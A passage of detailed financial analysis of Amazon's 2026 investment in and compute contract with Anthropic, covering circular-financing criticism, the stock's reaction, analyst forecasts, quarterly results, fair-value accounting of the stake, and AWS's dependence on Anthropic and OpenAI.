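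Google, which also designs its own chips, was therefore competing with Amazon to be Anthropic's main supplier. If Amazon had declined to invest, Anthropic could have moved more of its work to Google's TPUs, and Trainium would have lost its best outside user. Amazon hasn't said that this influenced its decision, but Google's deal made it riskier for Amazon to do nothing.

### How much of the $110 billion could be Amazon's own money

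People were already criticizing Amazon for circular financing before the Anthropic deal. In December 2025, when Amazon was considering a $10 billion investment in OpenAI, Charles Fitzgerald told Fortune (2025) that the investment was "a fake deal", or "more politely", a framework. He thought OpenAI had promised to buy far more computing than it could afford and that Amazon's money would help hide the gap.

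Amazon's investment could cover only part of the $110 billion that Anthropic owes. The table compares the two amounts.

| Amazon's money | Amount | Share of the $110 billion | What Anthropic must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The April investment | $5 billion | 4.5% | $105 billion |
| Everything invested from April to June 2026 | $10 billion | 9% | $100 billion |
| The whole April deal, if Anthropic draws it all | $25 billion | 23% | $85 billion |
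| The same, plus the $8 billion from 2023 to 2025 | $33 billion | 30% | $77 billion |

The last row uses the harshest way of counting, which is probably unfair because Anthropic had most likely spent much of the earlier money before the new contract began.

However, these percentages cover ten years, and Amazon's money arrives early. Anthropic has until about May 2029 to draw any of the remaining $15 billion it wants. The minimum averages out to $33 billion over the contract's first three years, so Amazon's $25 billion could cover about three quarters of that, but Amazon would contribute nothing in the last seven years. The criticism is therefore much stronger for AWS's growth in 2027 or 2028 than for the contract as a whole.

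Anthropic doesn't need Amazon's investment to pay its Amazon bill. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, six times the average annual minimum it must pay Amazon. It also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, much of it from investors that don't sell it computing.

Several of Anthropic's other suppliers also finance it, including Google. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, leases equipment to Anthropic and will accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes, Rijo reported.

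The Broadcom notes are a purer case of a supplier financing its own sales than anything in Amazon's deal. Anthropic can use them only to cover the rent and cannot draw them in cash. They carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent with a note and settled it five years later, it would owe $1.56 billion.

If all five suppliers provided everything they have offered since November 2025, about $122 billion, they would cover less than 14 percent of Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments. Customers and other investors have to provide the rest.

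### Replies to the criticism

On the day of the Anthropic deal, Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their cloud bills at Duckbill, asked how much of Amazon's investment would be AWS credits, according to Stocktwits' *AMZN Stock Extends Gains Overnight On Anthropic Boost*. Anthropic could spend credits only on Amazon's own services. Amazon's filings describe the further $20 billion as cash, which Anthropic can use for salaries or Google's chips. But the difference is smaller than it seems, because a company that owes AWS $11 billion a year and receives $5 billion from Amazon can spend the $5 billion on salaries and pay AWS with the money it would otherwise have spent on salaries.

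The CNBC commentator Jim Cramer defended the deal, arguing that companies make circular deals to "puff up earnings" but that this one didn't inflate Amazon's. He said Amazon had the computing capacity Anthropic needed, so it could make Anthropic both pay for it and accept an investment. He was probably right that Amazon had the stronger bargaining position, since Anthropic sold its shares at less than half the price others were offering.

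He was wrong about earnings, though, because AWS records revenue when Anthropic pays for computing, wherever the money came from. Amazon also records a profit when Anthropic's value rises, and that value depends partly on the computing Amazon provides.

A better reply is that Anthropic is using the capacity. Fitzgerald's criticism is strongest when a customer orders computing it doesn't need because the supplier is paying. Anthropic bought $5 billion of extra computing from other suppliers in a single quarter, which a company with idle chips would not have done. Its customers are mostly businesses that pay by usage, so its revenue is good evidence of demand at today's prices.

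Amazon also pays Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. When the older loans come due, Amazon can choose to be repaid through a reduction in those payments, according to Zinner. Anthropic would then repay Amazon by supplying it with services, much as OpenAI might pay AWS with money Amazon had invested in it.

### If demand for Claude falls

Anthropic's spending commitments to its suppliers far exceed its contracted revenue. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage. Many can use less or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, just over 1 percent of what it had committed to spend on computing by November.

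Anthropic's bills are also about to rise. It has to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Its cash, short-term investments and unused credit could cover that sum twice. But it could not pay this much every year for many years without much higher revenue, and it told investors it expected its growth rate to decline.

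If demand fell, Anthropic would probably give up the SpaceXAI capacity first, because it can do so on 90 days' notice. It would still owe Amazon, Google and Microsoft an average of about $34 billion a year, which is half of its revenue at the third quarter's rate. If its revenue halved, paying these three companies would leave nothing for salaries, research or Broadcom's rent.

Anthropic's revenue could also fall even if people used Claude more. The company warns that it may have to cut its token prices, which seems likely if Jassy is right that six to eight models will soon be good enough for nearly everything. AWS would benefit from that competition because it sells many models, but the competition would hurt the two developers that owe AWS the most. Anthropic is trying to reduce the risk by offering discounts to large customers that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums.

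Amazon has more money at stake in the data centers than in its Anthropic shares. Epoch AI estimates that data centers cost $44 billion per gigawatt, so the first gigawatt would cost more than the whole $25 billion investment, and all 5 would cost $220 billion. Amazon's Trainium chips should lower that cost, and Amazon can delay the later gigawatts if Anthropic struggles.

It could also rent the finished ones to other customers. That would have been easy in April 2026. Two large customers had each asked to buy all of AWS's Graviton capacity for the year, and Jassy had turned them down. It would be much harder if demand slumped. Many customers would also have to adapt their software before they could use Trainium.

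## How Amazon's stock moved after the announcement

Amazon's shares were up 2.8 percent before the market opened on the first trading day after the Anthropic announcement. They lost about three quarters of that gain by the close, ending the day up 0.7 percent.

### From Monday evening to Tuesday's close

Amazon closed at $248.28 on Monday 20 April, down 0.9 percent on the day. Regular trading in New York ended at 4 pm, and Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Anthropic Expand Strategic Collaboration* (2026), an update of an earlier report, appeared at 4:43 pm. The news therefore seems to have come around or after the close, so Monday's closing price is a fair starting point for measuring the reaction.

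The shares rose quickly in after-hours trading. *Amazon Going Skynet?* (Ashraf, 2026) reported a 2 percent gain at 5:50 pm, and Reuters' *Amazon to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported a gain of around 2.7 percent. The shares reached $255.26 before the market opened on Tuesday, according to Benzinga's *Why Amazon Shares Are Trading Higher; Here Are 20 Stocks Moving Premarket* (2026). Most of the later prices in the table come from Investing.com's price history, *Amazon.com Inc (AMZN)*.

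| New York time | Price | Change from Monday's close |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 20 April, close | $248.28 | |
| Tuesday 21 April, before the opening | $255.26 | +2.8% |
| Tuesday, opening at 9:30 am | $255.09 | +2.7% |
| Tuesday, about 10 am | $251.97 | +1.5% |
| Tuesday, 10:45 am | $252.74 | +1.8% |
| Tuesday, close | $249.91 | +0.7% |
| Wednesday 22 April, close | $255.36 | +2.9% |
| Thursday 23 April, close | $255.08 | +2.7% |
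| Friday 24 April, during trading | $262.35 | +5.7% |
| Wednesday 29 April, close (before quarterly results) | $263.04 | +5.9% |

*Amazon Deepens AI Infra Partnership With Anthropic* (Raghunath, 2026) gave Amazon's share price on 21 April as $250, which matches the official close. The stock opened at its high for the day and closed 2 percent below that price, losing most of its initial jump.

Five-minute prices in Bloomberg Linea's *Quote AMZN* (2026) show that the gain had shrunk from 2.7 to 1.5 percent by about 10 am. The wider market explains only part of this fall, since the main indexes had solid gains for roughly the first two hours, according to Briefing.com's *Choppy session as earnings ramp up meets ceasefire uncertainty* (2026). The early price was probably too high. Relatively few people trade overnight, so a small number of eager buyers can push a stock above what large investors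 will pay in the morning.

Amazon's stock lost another 1.1 percentage points between 10:45 am and the close, and the fall in the wider market is enough to explain the drop. Vice President JD Vance called off a trip to Pakistan for talks on extending a ceasefire with Iran. The Dow Jones index went from a gain of 400 points to a loss of 293, a swing of about 1.4 percent, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 4/21/2026* (2026).

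Trading in Amazon was also fairly quiet for a day with such major news. Investors traded 42.9 million shares on Tuesday, compared with 39.5 million on Monday and 72.7 million on 14 April, when Amazon announced it was buying the satellite company Globalstar.

### Separating the deal from the market

Amazon rose 0.7 percent on a day when most stocks fell, so the gain understates how well it did. Economists correct for this with an event study. They first estimate how the stock usually moves with an index, often using about a year of trading days before the news. The main result is the stock's beta. A beta of 1.3 means the stock tends to rise or fall 1.3 percent when the index rises or falls 1 percent. They then estimate the return they would have expected on the day of the news, given what the index did, and subtract it from the actual return to get the abnormal return.

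The simplest version assumes a beta of 1, so the expected return is just the index's own. On 21 April Amazon rose 0.66 percent and the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, fell 0.63 percent:

abnormal return = 0.66% − (−0.63%) = 1.29%

The choice of index makes little difference. Measured against the Nasdaq composite, which contains more technology companies and fell 0.59 percent, Amazon's abnormal return was 1.25 percent. Measured against the S&P 500 with an assumed beta of 1.3, it was about 1.5 percent. The deal may therefore have added about 1.3 percent to Amazon's value, roughly twice the rise in its closing share price.

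The deal may have moved Amazon's stock, but a move of about 1.3 percent is hard to call unusual for it. The stock rose or fell by more than 1.29 percent on 10 of the 19 trading days from 24 March to 20 April. Those weeks were turbulent, and the daily figures include the market's own swings, so a proper test would compare abnormal returns on all of these days.

Other news also affected the result. Apple, one of the largest companies in both indexes, fell 2.5 percent after announcing that Tim Cook would step down as chief executive. This pulled the indexes down, which made Amazon look slightly better by comparison. The same day, President Trump told CNBC that a deal for the Defense Department to use Anthropic's models was "possible", as MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026) reported. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, so Trump's comment gave Amazon investors a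 second reason to be pleased about Anthropic.

A longer window would include trades by investors who took a few days to study the deal. Amazon's stock gained 5.9 percent from 20 April to the close on 29 April, just before the company reported results. The S&P 500 had gained only 0.4 percent by 28 April, based on the closing level in KRMG's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 4/28/2026* (2026). But during those days investors were also trading in anticipation of the results, several analysts raised their forecasts, OpenAI's models became available on AWS, and there was a new cloud deal with Meta. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the gap of more than 5 percentage points came from the Anthropic deal.

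### Was the reaction a sensible size?

Amazon was worth about $2.67 trillion at Monday's close, so each percentage point is worth almost $27 billion.

- The pre-market rise of 2.8 percent added $75 billion.
- The closing rise of 0.66 percent added $17.5 billion.
- The abnormal return of 1.29 percent comes to about $34 billion.

These sums can be set against the profit Amazon could expect from Anthropic's minimum commitment, which averages $11 billion a year for ten years. (In April investors knew only that it was more than $100 billion, or $10 billion a year, which would lower the results by a tenth.)

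Money that arrives later is worth less today. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth 39 cents now, and ten yearly payments of a dollar are worth $6.14 in total. *BofA and KeyBanc Just Upgraded Amazon* (Asuncion, 2026) reports that AWS's operating margin was 35.4 percent in 2025. If Amazon earned that margin on Anthropic's payments and paid tax at 21 percent, it would keep about $3.1 billion a year, with a present value of $18.9 billion. The table also shows results for half that margin, because such a large customer probably gets a discount, and for two other discount rates.

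| Operating margin | Value today at 8% | At 10% | At 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35.4% | $20.6 billion | $18.9 billion | $17.4 billion |
| 17.7% | $10.3 billion | $9.5 billion | $8.7 billion |

The $17.5 billion rise in Amazon's market value at the close fits the top row of the table well. The abnormal gain of $34 billion is larger than any figure in the table, though the discount on Amazon's new Anthropic shares was worth perhaps another $5 billion.

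The pre-market rise of $75 billion is much harder to justify. If Anthropic used all 5 gigawatts throughout the deal, at the $6.25 billion per gigawatt per year that OpenAI's contract roughly implies, the profit would be worth about $54 billion today, even at the full margin. To reach $75 billion, investors had to believe that the deal would bring Amazon other business, for example by persuading more customers to use Trainium.

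If anything, the table overstates Amazon's gain. Amazon pays for a chip at the start but deducts its cost from operating profit gradually, as the chip wears out. If Amazon had an average of $20 billion tied up in machines for Anthropic (an invented figure), a 10 percent return on that money would require $2 billion a year, about half of the operating profit before tax. The margin may also be too high. Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), at the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributed a rise of 2.1 percentage points in AWS's margin in early 2026 mainly to customers' growing use of Claude through Bedrock. Renting chips to Anthropic is a different business and may well earn a lower margin.

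Not all of the $11 billion minimum was new income for AWS, either. KeyBanc, a US bank, assumed that AWS received about 60 percent of Anthropic's spending, according to Yahoo Finance's *Amazon expected to report a strong quarter*. If that share applies to the roughly $9 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, Anthropic was already paying AWS close to $11 billion a year. The minimum would then have made existing income more secure but added little to it. Investors who expected Anthropic to keep growing on AWS had already counted most of this money. AWS was also so short of capacity that it could have rented many of the same machines to someone else.

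A rise in market value of $10 billion to $20 billion would have been reasonable for the minimum alone, and a larger one was defensible for an investor who expected Anthropic to go well beyond it. The stock price can't show which of these investors believed, because Amazon's stock moves 1 percent on most days, and that changes its market value by more than any figure in the table.

### What analysts and investors said

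Several accounts linked a Bank of America estimate of $1.3 billion in extra AWS revenue to the new deal. According to *Amazon's $33 Billion AI Anchor and the Satellite Sprint to Earnings* (2026), from the German site boerse-global, the expanded partnership alone could bring in that much in the quarter. But the estimate predates the deal and comes from an 8 April note by Post, Bansal and McDermott (2026), *Rapid corporate Claude adoption helps support AI capex investment thesis*. It concerns the first quarter, which had already ended.

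The three analysts started from Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which had grown by about $21 billion in the quarter. They assumed that Anthropic ran much of its work on AWS and was also spending more on training. On that basis, Anthropic could have increased AWS's revenue by more than $1.3 billion from the previous quarter. Other analysts expected AWS's total revenue to grow by only about $1 billion, while Bank of America thought $2 billion was possible. The estimate shows how much AWS's growth depended on Anthropic before April, but it does not cover the contract of 20 April.

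Bank of America also raised its price target, the price its analysts thought the stock should reach, from $275 to $298 hours before the announcement. MT Newswires' *BofA Securities Raises Price Target on Amazon.com to $298 From $275* (2026) reported the increase at 9:54 on Monday morning. KeyBanc raised its target from $285 to $325 in the same week. The average target was $281.85 on Monday morning, and both Asuncion and Raghunath still gave it as about $282 after the deal. Analysts liked the deal, but at first few seem to have decided that it made Amazon worth more. TD Cowen, for example, repeated its target of $300, according to AllMind, a site that publishes automated summaries of financial news.

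Briefing.com published its first analysis, *Amazon-Anthropic alliance deepens, strengthening competitive stance vs. Microsoft and Google* (2026), on Tuesday morning. It argued that the contract answered investors' worry about whether AI would bring in money, because it gave AWS a long-term customer. It also warned that the high cost of chips, data centers and the investment itself could reduce margins in the near term.

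Wells Fargo made the boldest forecast, expecting AWS to receive $115 billion from Anthropic in 2026 to 2028, according to AllMind's *Is Amazon’s Anthropic deal a strategic AI win or a cost burden?*. That is more than Anthropic must pay over ten years. It averages $38 billion a year, while Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the time was about $30 billion, so the forecast depended on Anthropic continuing to grow very fast. Amazon's 2.8 percent rise before Tuesday's opening would have seemed modest to an investor who accepted the forecast.

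UBS was nearly as optimistic. On 23 April it forecast that AWS would grow 38 percent in 2026, against an average forecast of 26 percent (MT Newswires, *Amazon AWS Growth Set to Outpace Street on AI Demand, UBS Says*, 2026). UBS expected the OpenAI and Anthropic deals to add nearly $200 billion to Amazon's backlog. Oppenheimer forecast 29 percent growth but said it could reach 42 percent if Amazon opened new capacity at a steady pace and earned as much from each gigawatt as before (de Sa-Mota, *Here's what Wall Street is saying about Amazon ahead of earnings*, 2026). The analysts therefore disagreed more about how fast Amazon could build than about the value of Anthropic's promise.

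Small investors were divided. On Stocktwits, a social network for traders, one user argued that Amazon had locked in $100 billion of revenue for $5 billion up front. Another was surprised to see "almost a $3T company moving like this on a $30B investment". A third asked why the stock had fallen earlier in the year on Amazon's AI investment but was now rising on even more of it. A reasonable explanation is that in April Amazon named a customer that was obliged to pay, whereas investors had to take its word that customers would come when it announced its spending plan in February.

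### The supposed 25 percent rise

Some accounts credited the deal with a far larger gain. *Amazon Shares Jump 25% After $100B Anthropic AI Deal*, on the financial site Rallies, reported that the stock rose more than 25 percent after the Anthropic contract and the agreement to supply Meta with Graviton chips.

Amazon's stock rose 25.7 percent before the deal was announced, from $199.34 on 27 March to $250.56 on 17 April, and then slipped on the day of the announcement. Figures for the whole month are also a misleading measure of the market's reaction. ConvexTrade's *Amazon (AMZN) in 2026* gives a gain of 25.9 percent for April, from $210.57 to $265.06, but more than two thirds of that gain had happened by the close on 20 April.

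The stock's largest daily gain in those weeks was 5.6 percent on 9 April, when Jassy published his letter to shareholders. It had risen 3.5 percent the day before, around the time the two-week ceasefire with Iran began, and it rose 3.8 percent on the day of the Globalstar announcement.

The best argument for crediting Anthropic with some of the earlier rise is that a careful reader of the letter could have guessed that one of the unannounced contracts it mentioned was Anthropic's. Amazon gained about $133 billion in market value on 9 April, nearly four times the abnormal gain on 21 April. But the letter also disclosed AWS's AI revenue and the size of the chip business for the first time, so even a generous estimate would credit Anthropic with only part of that day's gain.

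### Compared with the OpenAI announcements

Amazon's stock rose much more in November 2025, when OpenAI signed its $38 billion contract with AWS. The 4 percent gain that Fortune reported was worth around $100 billion, more than twice what OpenAI had agreed to pay over seven years, so profit from the contract can't explain it. Investors were probably reacting to the news that AWS had won a customer long tied to Microsoft. Amazon also didn't have to invest in OpenAI to get the order.

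The February 2026 agreement was far larger, with another $100 billion of spending on AWS, but Amazon's stock did not jump as it had before. It closed at $210 on 27 February, when the deal was announced, and at $208.39 the next trading day, according to ConvexTrade. The $210 close left it down about 9 percent for the year. Tom's Hardware had put the decline at about 8 percent when the deal came out, so the stock probably fell slightly that day. This time Amazon had promised OpenAI up to $50 billion, and investors were already unhappy about Amazon's spending plans.

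The April reaction falls between the two earlier ones. Anthropic's order was about as large as OpenAI's in February, and Amazon promised Anthropic half as much money in return as it had promised OpenAI. But Anthropic had been using AWS for years, so investors learned less from its order than from OpenAI's first contract.

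## Amazon's results after the deal, April to October 2026

Amazon reported results three times between the April deal and Anthropic's listing. AWS's annual growth rate rose each time, but net income doubled in the second quarter and then fell by two thirds in the next, mostly because of when Anthropic sold new shares.

| In billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
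| Date of report | 29 April | 30 July | 29 October |
| AWS revenue | 37.6 | 42.2 | 46.0 |
| AWS growth from a year earlier | 28% | 37% | 39% |
| AWS operating income | 14.2 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Amazon's total operating income | 23.9 | 27.5 | 28.1 |
| Pre-tax gains, mainly on Anthropic | 16.8 | 53.4 | under 0.1 |
| Net income | 30.3 | 62.6 | 20.7 |
| Net income without the gains (estimate) | 17.4 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
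| Free cash flow over twelve months | 1.2 | −7.6 | −42.4 |
| Backlog at the end of the quarter | 364 | 496 | 578 |

The estimate assumes that Amazon owes 23 percent tax on the gains, close to the rate it paid on all its income in the first quarter.

Operating income is the better guide to how the business did because it excludes gains on investments. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026), at the data company S&P Global, gave a similar warning about the second quarter, when Amazon's earnings per share beat forecasts by an unusually large amount. Operating income that quarter still included a small paper gain, because Amazon has to revalue some of its long-term electricity contracts. The gain was about $600 million, mostly at AWS, according to a transcript of the July earnings call, StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Without that gain, AWS's operating margin would have been about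 38 percent instead of 39.

Amazon's results supported the optimistic forecasts made in April. AWS revenue rose by $2.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, from the $35.6 billion that Amazon (2026) reported for the previous quarter, as Bank of America had thought possible. Over the first three quarters of 2026, AWS grew about 35 percent, close to the 38 percent that UBS had forecast for the year and far above the average forecast of 26 percent.

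### How Anthropic's value gets into Amazon's profit

On 30 September Amazon carried its Anthropic investment at $238.7 billion, about 13 times the $18 billion it had paid. According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the total consisted of $146.2 billion of convertible notes and $92.5 billion of non-voting preferred shares. Amazon has to value the notes and the shares by different rules.

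Amazon estimates the fair value of the notes every quarter, even if no Anthropic securities have traded. Fair value is the price Amazon could get by selling the notes. Changes in the estimate change shareholders' equity but not net income. Accounting rules treat the notes this way because the notes are debt that Amazon might sell.

The preferred shares have no market price, so Amazon changes their recorded value only when it sees a new price for similar shares, usually in a funding round, or when the shares have clearly lost value. It records the whole change in net income. When a note converts into preferred shares, Amazon also moves the note's accumulated gain into net income.

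Both routes contributed to the $16.8 billion gain in the first quarter, according to Amazon's quarterly report. Amazon raised the value of its preferred shares by $12.3 billion after Anthropic's February funding round. It also converted some notes into shares. The balances in the report imply that the notes had cost about $0.4 billion and the shares were worth about $4.9 billion, a gain of $4.5 billion.

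The second-quarter gain came almost entirely from the Series H round in May and June. Amazon's preferred shares in Anthropic were worth $32.0 billion at the end of March. Amazon then bought another $10 billion of them, as Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026) reported. Their value barely changed in the third quarter, so they must have been worth about $92.5 billion by the end of June. If Amazon converted no more notes in the second quarter, the rise in share price accounts for roughly $50 billion of that quarter's $53.4 billion gain.

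Amazon received none of the $53.4 billion in cash, so it subtracted the whole amount from net income when calculating operating cash flow. It also added back $17.7 billion of tax that it had recorded but did not yet have to pay. After these and other adjustments, operating cash flow for the quarter was $45.4 billion, compared with net income of $62.6 billion.

In the third quarter Anthropic held no new funding round, and Amazon adjusted the value of its preferred shares in the company by only $39 million. Amazon's net income fell 2.4 percent from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). The third quarter of 2025 had included $9.5 billion of gains on Anthropic, and without those gains net income would have risen by about half.

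Amazon's Anthropic notes rose in value from $42.2 billion at the end of March to $146.2 billion at the end of September. This $104 billion increase was about two thirds of Amazon's gain on Anthropic in those six months, but net income did not include it.

### Why the same notes had two values

Cape Fear Advisors converted the valuations of 30 September into prices per common share:

| Investment | Valued by | Total | Per common share |
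|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred shares | Amazon | $92.5 billion | $56.40 |
| Notes | Anthropic | $130.5 billion | $70.91 |
| Notes | Amazon | $146.2 billion | $79.44 |

Amazon's two figures differ by about 40 percent even though both investments are claims on the same company. The preferred shares reflect the last price Amazon could observe, from Series H, which is $58.90 a share after adjusting for a later stock split. For the notes, Amazon also had to consider expected share sales, the largest of which by September was Anthropic's IPO. At the price used for the notes, the preferred shares would have been worth about $38 billion more.

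The $15.7 billion difference between Amazon's and Anthropic's figures for the notes is harder to explain. Anthropic owes the notes, so it records them as a liability, also at fair value. Nobody trades the notes, so each company has to make its own assumptions. Amazon's quarterly report lists some of the judgments, including how soon Anthropic might go public, what its shares might sell for and how much to deduct because the notes are hard to sell.

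Small differences in those assumptions are enough to produce the gap. Anthropic's figure is 11 percent below Amazon's, which would happen if both companies expected the same share price but only Anthropic deducted 11 percent for the difficulty of selling. The expected IPO price was also uncertain. When Anthropic published a range of $70 to $78 in November, its valuation of the notes was just above the bottom of that range and Amazon's was above the top.

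Cape Fear Advisors points out that a company's valuation of its own debt also reflects the risk that it won't pay, so some gap is normal. That risk probably explains little of the gap here, because Amazon paid only about $6 billion for the remaining notes and nearly all their value comes from the right to convert them into shares.

The companies also record increases in the notes' value in opposite ways, Amazon as a gain and Anthropic as a loss. As Anthropic became more valuable, its liability for the notes grew, and it recorded a charge of $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A higher estimate would have increased the loss it showed investors just before its IPO. The estimate mattered less to Amazon because its gains on the notes don't count toward net income.

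### Why the spending plan rose to $220 billion

In July, Jassy raised Amazon's planned capital expenditure for 2026 from about $200 billion to $220 billion, blaming the price of memory chips. Amazon did not raise its capacity target, which was still to have twice as much power at the end of 2027 as in 2025, so most of the extra $20 billion apparently reflected higher prices for the same equipment.

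Amazon may not be able to pass this cost on to its largest customers. When an analyst asked how AWS's contracts deal with inflation, Jassy said that agreed prices hold for the length of a contract, while new contracts take current costs into account. If Anthropic's April contract works this way, Amazon has to absorb the higher memory prices on the machines it had already promised.

Jassy said that even $220 billion would not buy enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and that he expected Amazon to fall short again in 2027. Customers had already reserved most of the capacity planned for 2027 and much of the capacity planned for 2028.

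Jassy also explained how Amazon expects to get its money back. It starts paying for a data center about two years before it can install servers there, but it buys the servers only a few months before customers use them, so it could stop buying them fairly quickly if demand disappeared. He said the servers and network equipment pay for themselves in a little under three years on average and last at least five or six years. Most new AI contracts run for at least five years, which should leave two or three years of surplus cash.

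That average may be too favorable for the largest contracts. If Trainium hardware costs about $21 billion per gigawatt (Epoch AI's estimate less 30 percent), Amazon would need 3.4 years to recover that cost at the rent OpenAI's contract roughly implies, before paying for electricity. The real rent is probably higher, but Amazon would still have little margin if the chips wore out early.

### How much of AWS depends on Anthropic and OpenAI

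Amazon's future revenue depends on the two developers much more than its current revenue does.

Anthropic and OpenAI's known commitments total $248 billion, about 43 percent of the September backlog, and probably account for most of its recent growth. In July, Wells Fargo analyst Ken Gawrelski noted that the backlog, then $496 billion, was 2.5 times as large as in the third quarter of 2025. The earlier backlog was therefore about $200 billion, and it grew by around $380 billion in the year to September 2026. Both companies signed their current contracts during that year, so their commitments could explain up to 65 percent of the increase.

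Anthropic signed its contract in April, so the $364 billion backlog at the end of March did not include it. By the end of June the backlog had risen by $132 billion, and Anthropic's minimum commitment of $110 billion could account for most of that increase. The further rise of $82 billion by the end of September is harder to attribute. Amazon said many customers had signed new agreements since July, including OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, but gave no amounts.

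The true share could therefore be higher than 43 percent. It could also be lower, because Anthropic and OpenAI have already paid for some of the computing they promised to buy, and AWS removes those payments from the backlog as it earns them.

Trainium depends on the two companies even more heavily. Amazon had more than $225 billion of Trainium commitments in April, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Their latest contracts could account for almost nine tenths of that total, though some of the money will pay for other services. In July, Amazon named Uber, Pinterest and several start-ups as Trainium customers. These companies are better evidence that Amazon can sell the chip without investing in the buyer, but their orders must be small by comparison.

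Amazon doesn't publish its revenue from either developer, so their share of its current revenue has to be estimated. If KeyBanc was right about AWS's share of Anthropic's computing spending, Anthropic paid AWS about $5.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 7 percent of AWS's revenue. AWS's revenue was about $20 billion higher than in the first half of 2025. The estimated $5.4 billion equals little more than a quarter of that increase, and Anthropic's contribution to the growth would be smaller because it was already a large customer a year earlier.

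OpenAI probably contributed less. Its original $38 billion contract averages $1.4 billion a quarter, or about 3 percent of AWS's third-quarter revenue. Amazon (2026) reported in April that the Trainium capacity OpenAI ordered in February will not start to become available until 2027.

Amazon's own figures also suggest that services other than AI supplied part of AWS's growth. In the second quarter, AWS's AI business had run-rate revenue of just over $25 billion, or about $6.3 billion a quarter. AWS's total quarterly revenue was $11.3 billion higher than a year earlier. Even if all the AI revenue had been new, other services would have supplied about $5 billion of the growth. The two kinds of revenue can't be separated cleanly, because AI developers also rent ordinary processors and storage. Jassy said that the developers were consuming "gobs and gobs of compute" and that AI was increasing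 demand for AWS's older services.

These estimates also leave out Amazon's fees on Claude and OpenAI's models. Customers spent more on Bedrock in the second quarter of 2026 than in all earlier quarters combined. Amazon doesn't say which models customers paid for, but much of this spending would probably have gone elsewhere if AWS had not offered the leading models.

US accounting rules require a company to report when a single customer brings in 10 percent or more of its revenue. The test applies to all of Amazon's revenue, including retail, so the threshold is about $20 billion a quarter. Anthropic could become by far the largest AWS customer without reaching it. Still, Amazon discloses more than its competitors do. Cape Fear Advisors found that Alphabet's 2026 filings describe a $20 billion commitment to Anthropic as one to "a private company."

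AWS's contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI are not enough to produce the growth Jassy forecast in October, more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. If AWS takes in $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026, its revenue for the year will be about $176 billion, and 40 percent growth would add $70 billion in 2027. Anthropic already seems to pay AWS about as much as its contract minimum. OpenAI's new commitment averages $12.5 billion a year, less than a fifth of the increase. Amazon therefore needs Anthropic to spend well above its minimum or other customers to bring in a large amount of new business.

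### Why the shares fell in October

Amazon's stock closed 0.8 percent higher the day after the April results. On 30 July it rose more than 9 percent in after-hours trading, according to Fortune (2026), although Amazon had just added $20 billion to its spending plan. On 29 October it fell about 7 percent after hours, D'Innocenzio reported, although AWS had posted its fastest growth in nearly five years and Amazon had left its 2026 spending plan unchanged.

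Investors' expectations are part of the explanation. In July Amazon reported sales $4.2 billion above the forecast given in Axios' *Amazon revenue soars as AI investments pay off* (2026). In October it reported sales of $201.9 billion and earnings of $1.89 a share, below the $202.2 billion and $1.97 that analysts expected, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026). AWS beat its forecast, but only by 1.3 percent, or about $600 million.

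AWS's quarterly revenue growth also slowed, from $4.6 billion, or 12 percent, in the second quarter to $3.8 billion, or 9 percent, in the third. The annual growth rate still went up because it compares each quarter with the same one a year earlier. A rise of 9 percent every quarter compounds to about 41 percent a year, so the third-quarter result was consistent with Jassy's forecast but gave investors no reason to expect more.

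The rest of Amazon looked weaker. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, pointed to disappointing advertising sales and a holiday-quarter operating income forecast of $28.5 billion to $33.5 billion, below analysts' predictions. Bao reported that online store sales grew only 2 percent, the slowest rate since early 2023.

Some of this was due to timing. In most large countries, Amazon moved Prime Day, its annual sale, from the third quarter in 2025 to the second quarter in 2026. The move reduced Amazon's third-quarter sales growth by about 4 percentage points. It probably also contributed to the drop in advertising growth from 26 percent to 11 percent. But advertising sales rose about 18 percent over the two quarters combined, compared with 22 percent at the end of 2025, so timing doesn't explain the whole slowdown.

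Cash flow was the more serious worry. Amazon spent $75.9 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, up from $53.1 billion in the second. Over twelve months its operations generated $168.3 billion in cash, which covered about 80 percent of its net spending on property and equipment. Free cash flow over the same period was almost $35 billion lower than the figure Amazon reported in July.

The day before the results, *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reported that investors hoped to hear what Amazon would spend in 2027. Amazon said only that spending would increase significantly. Investors already knew that demand was strong and that customers had booked most of AWS's capacity for 2027. The prospect of another year of heavy borrowing or shrinking cash reserves was new.

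Amazon also reported at a bad time. The evening before, Alphabet had reported disappointing growth and a larger cash outflow, and its shares fell sharply the next day. Amazon's results gave investors the same two reasons to worry about the cost of AI. It is impossible to say how much each piece of news contributed, and after-hours prices can overshoot, as Amazon's did in April.

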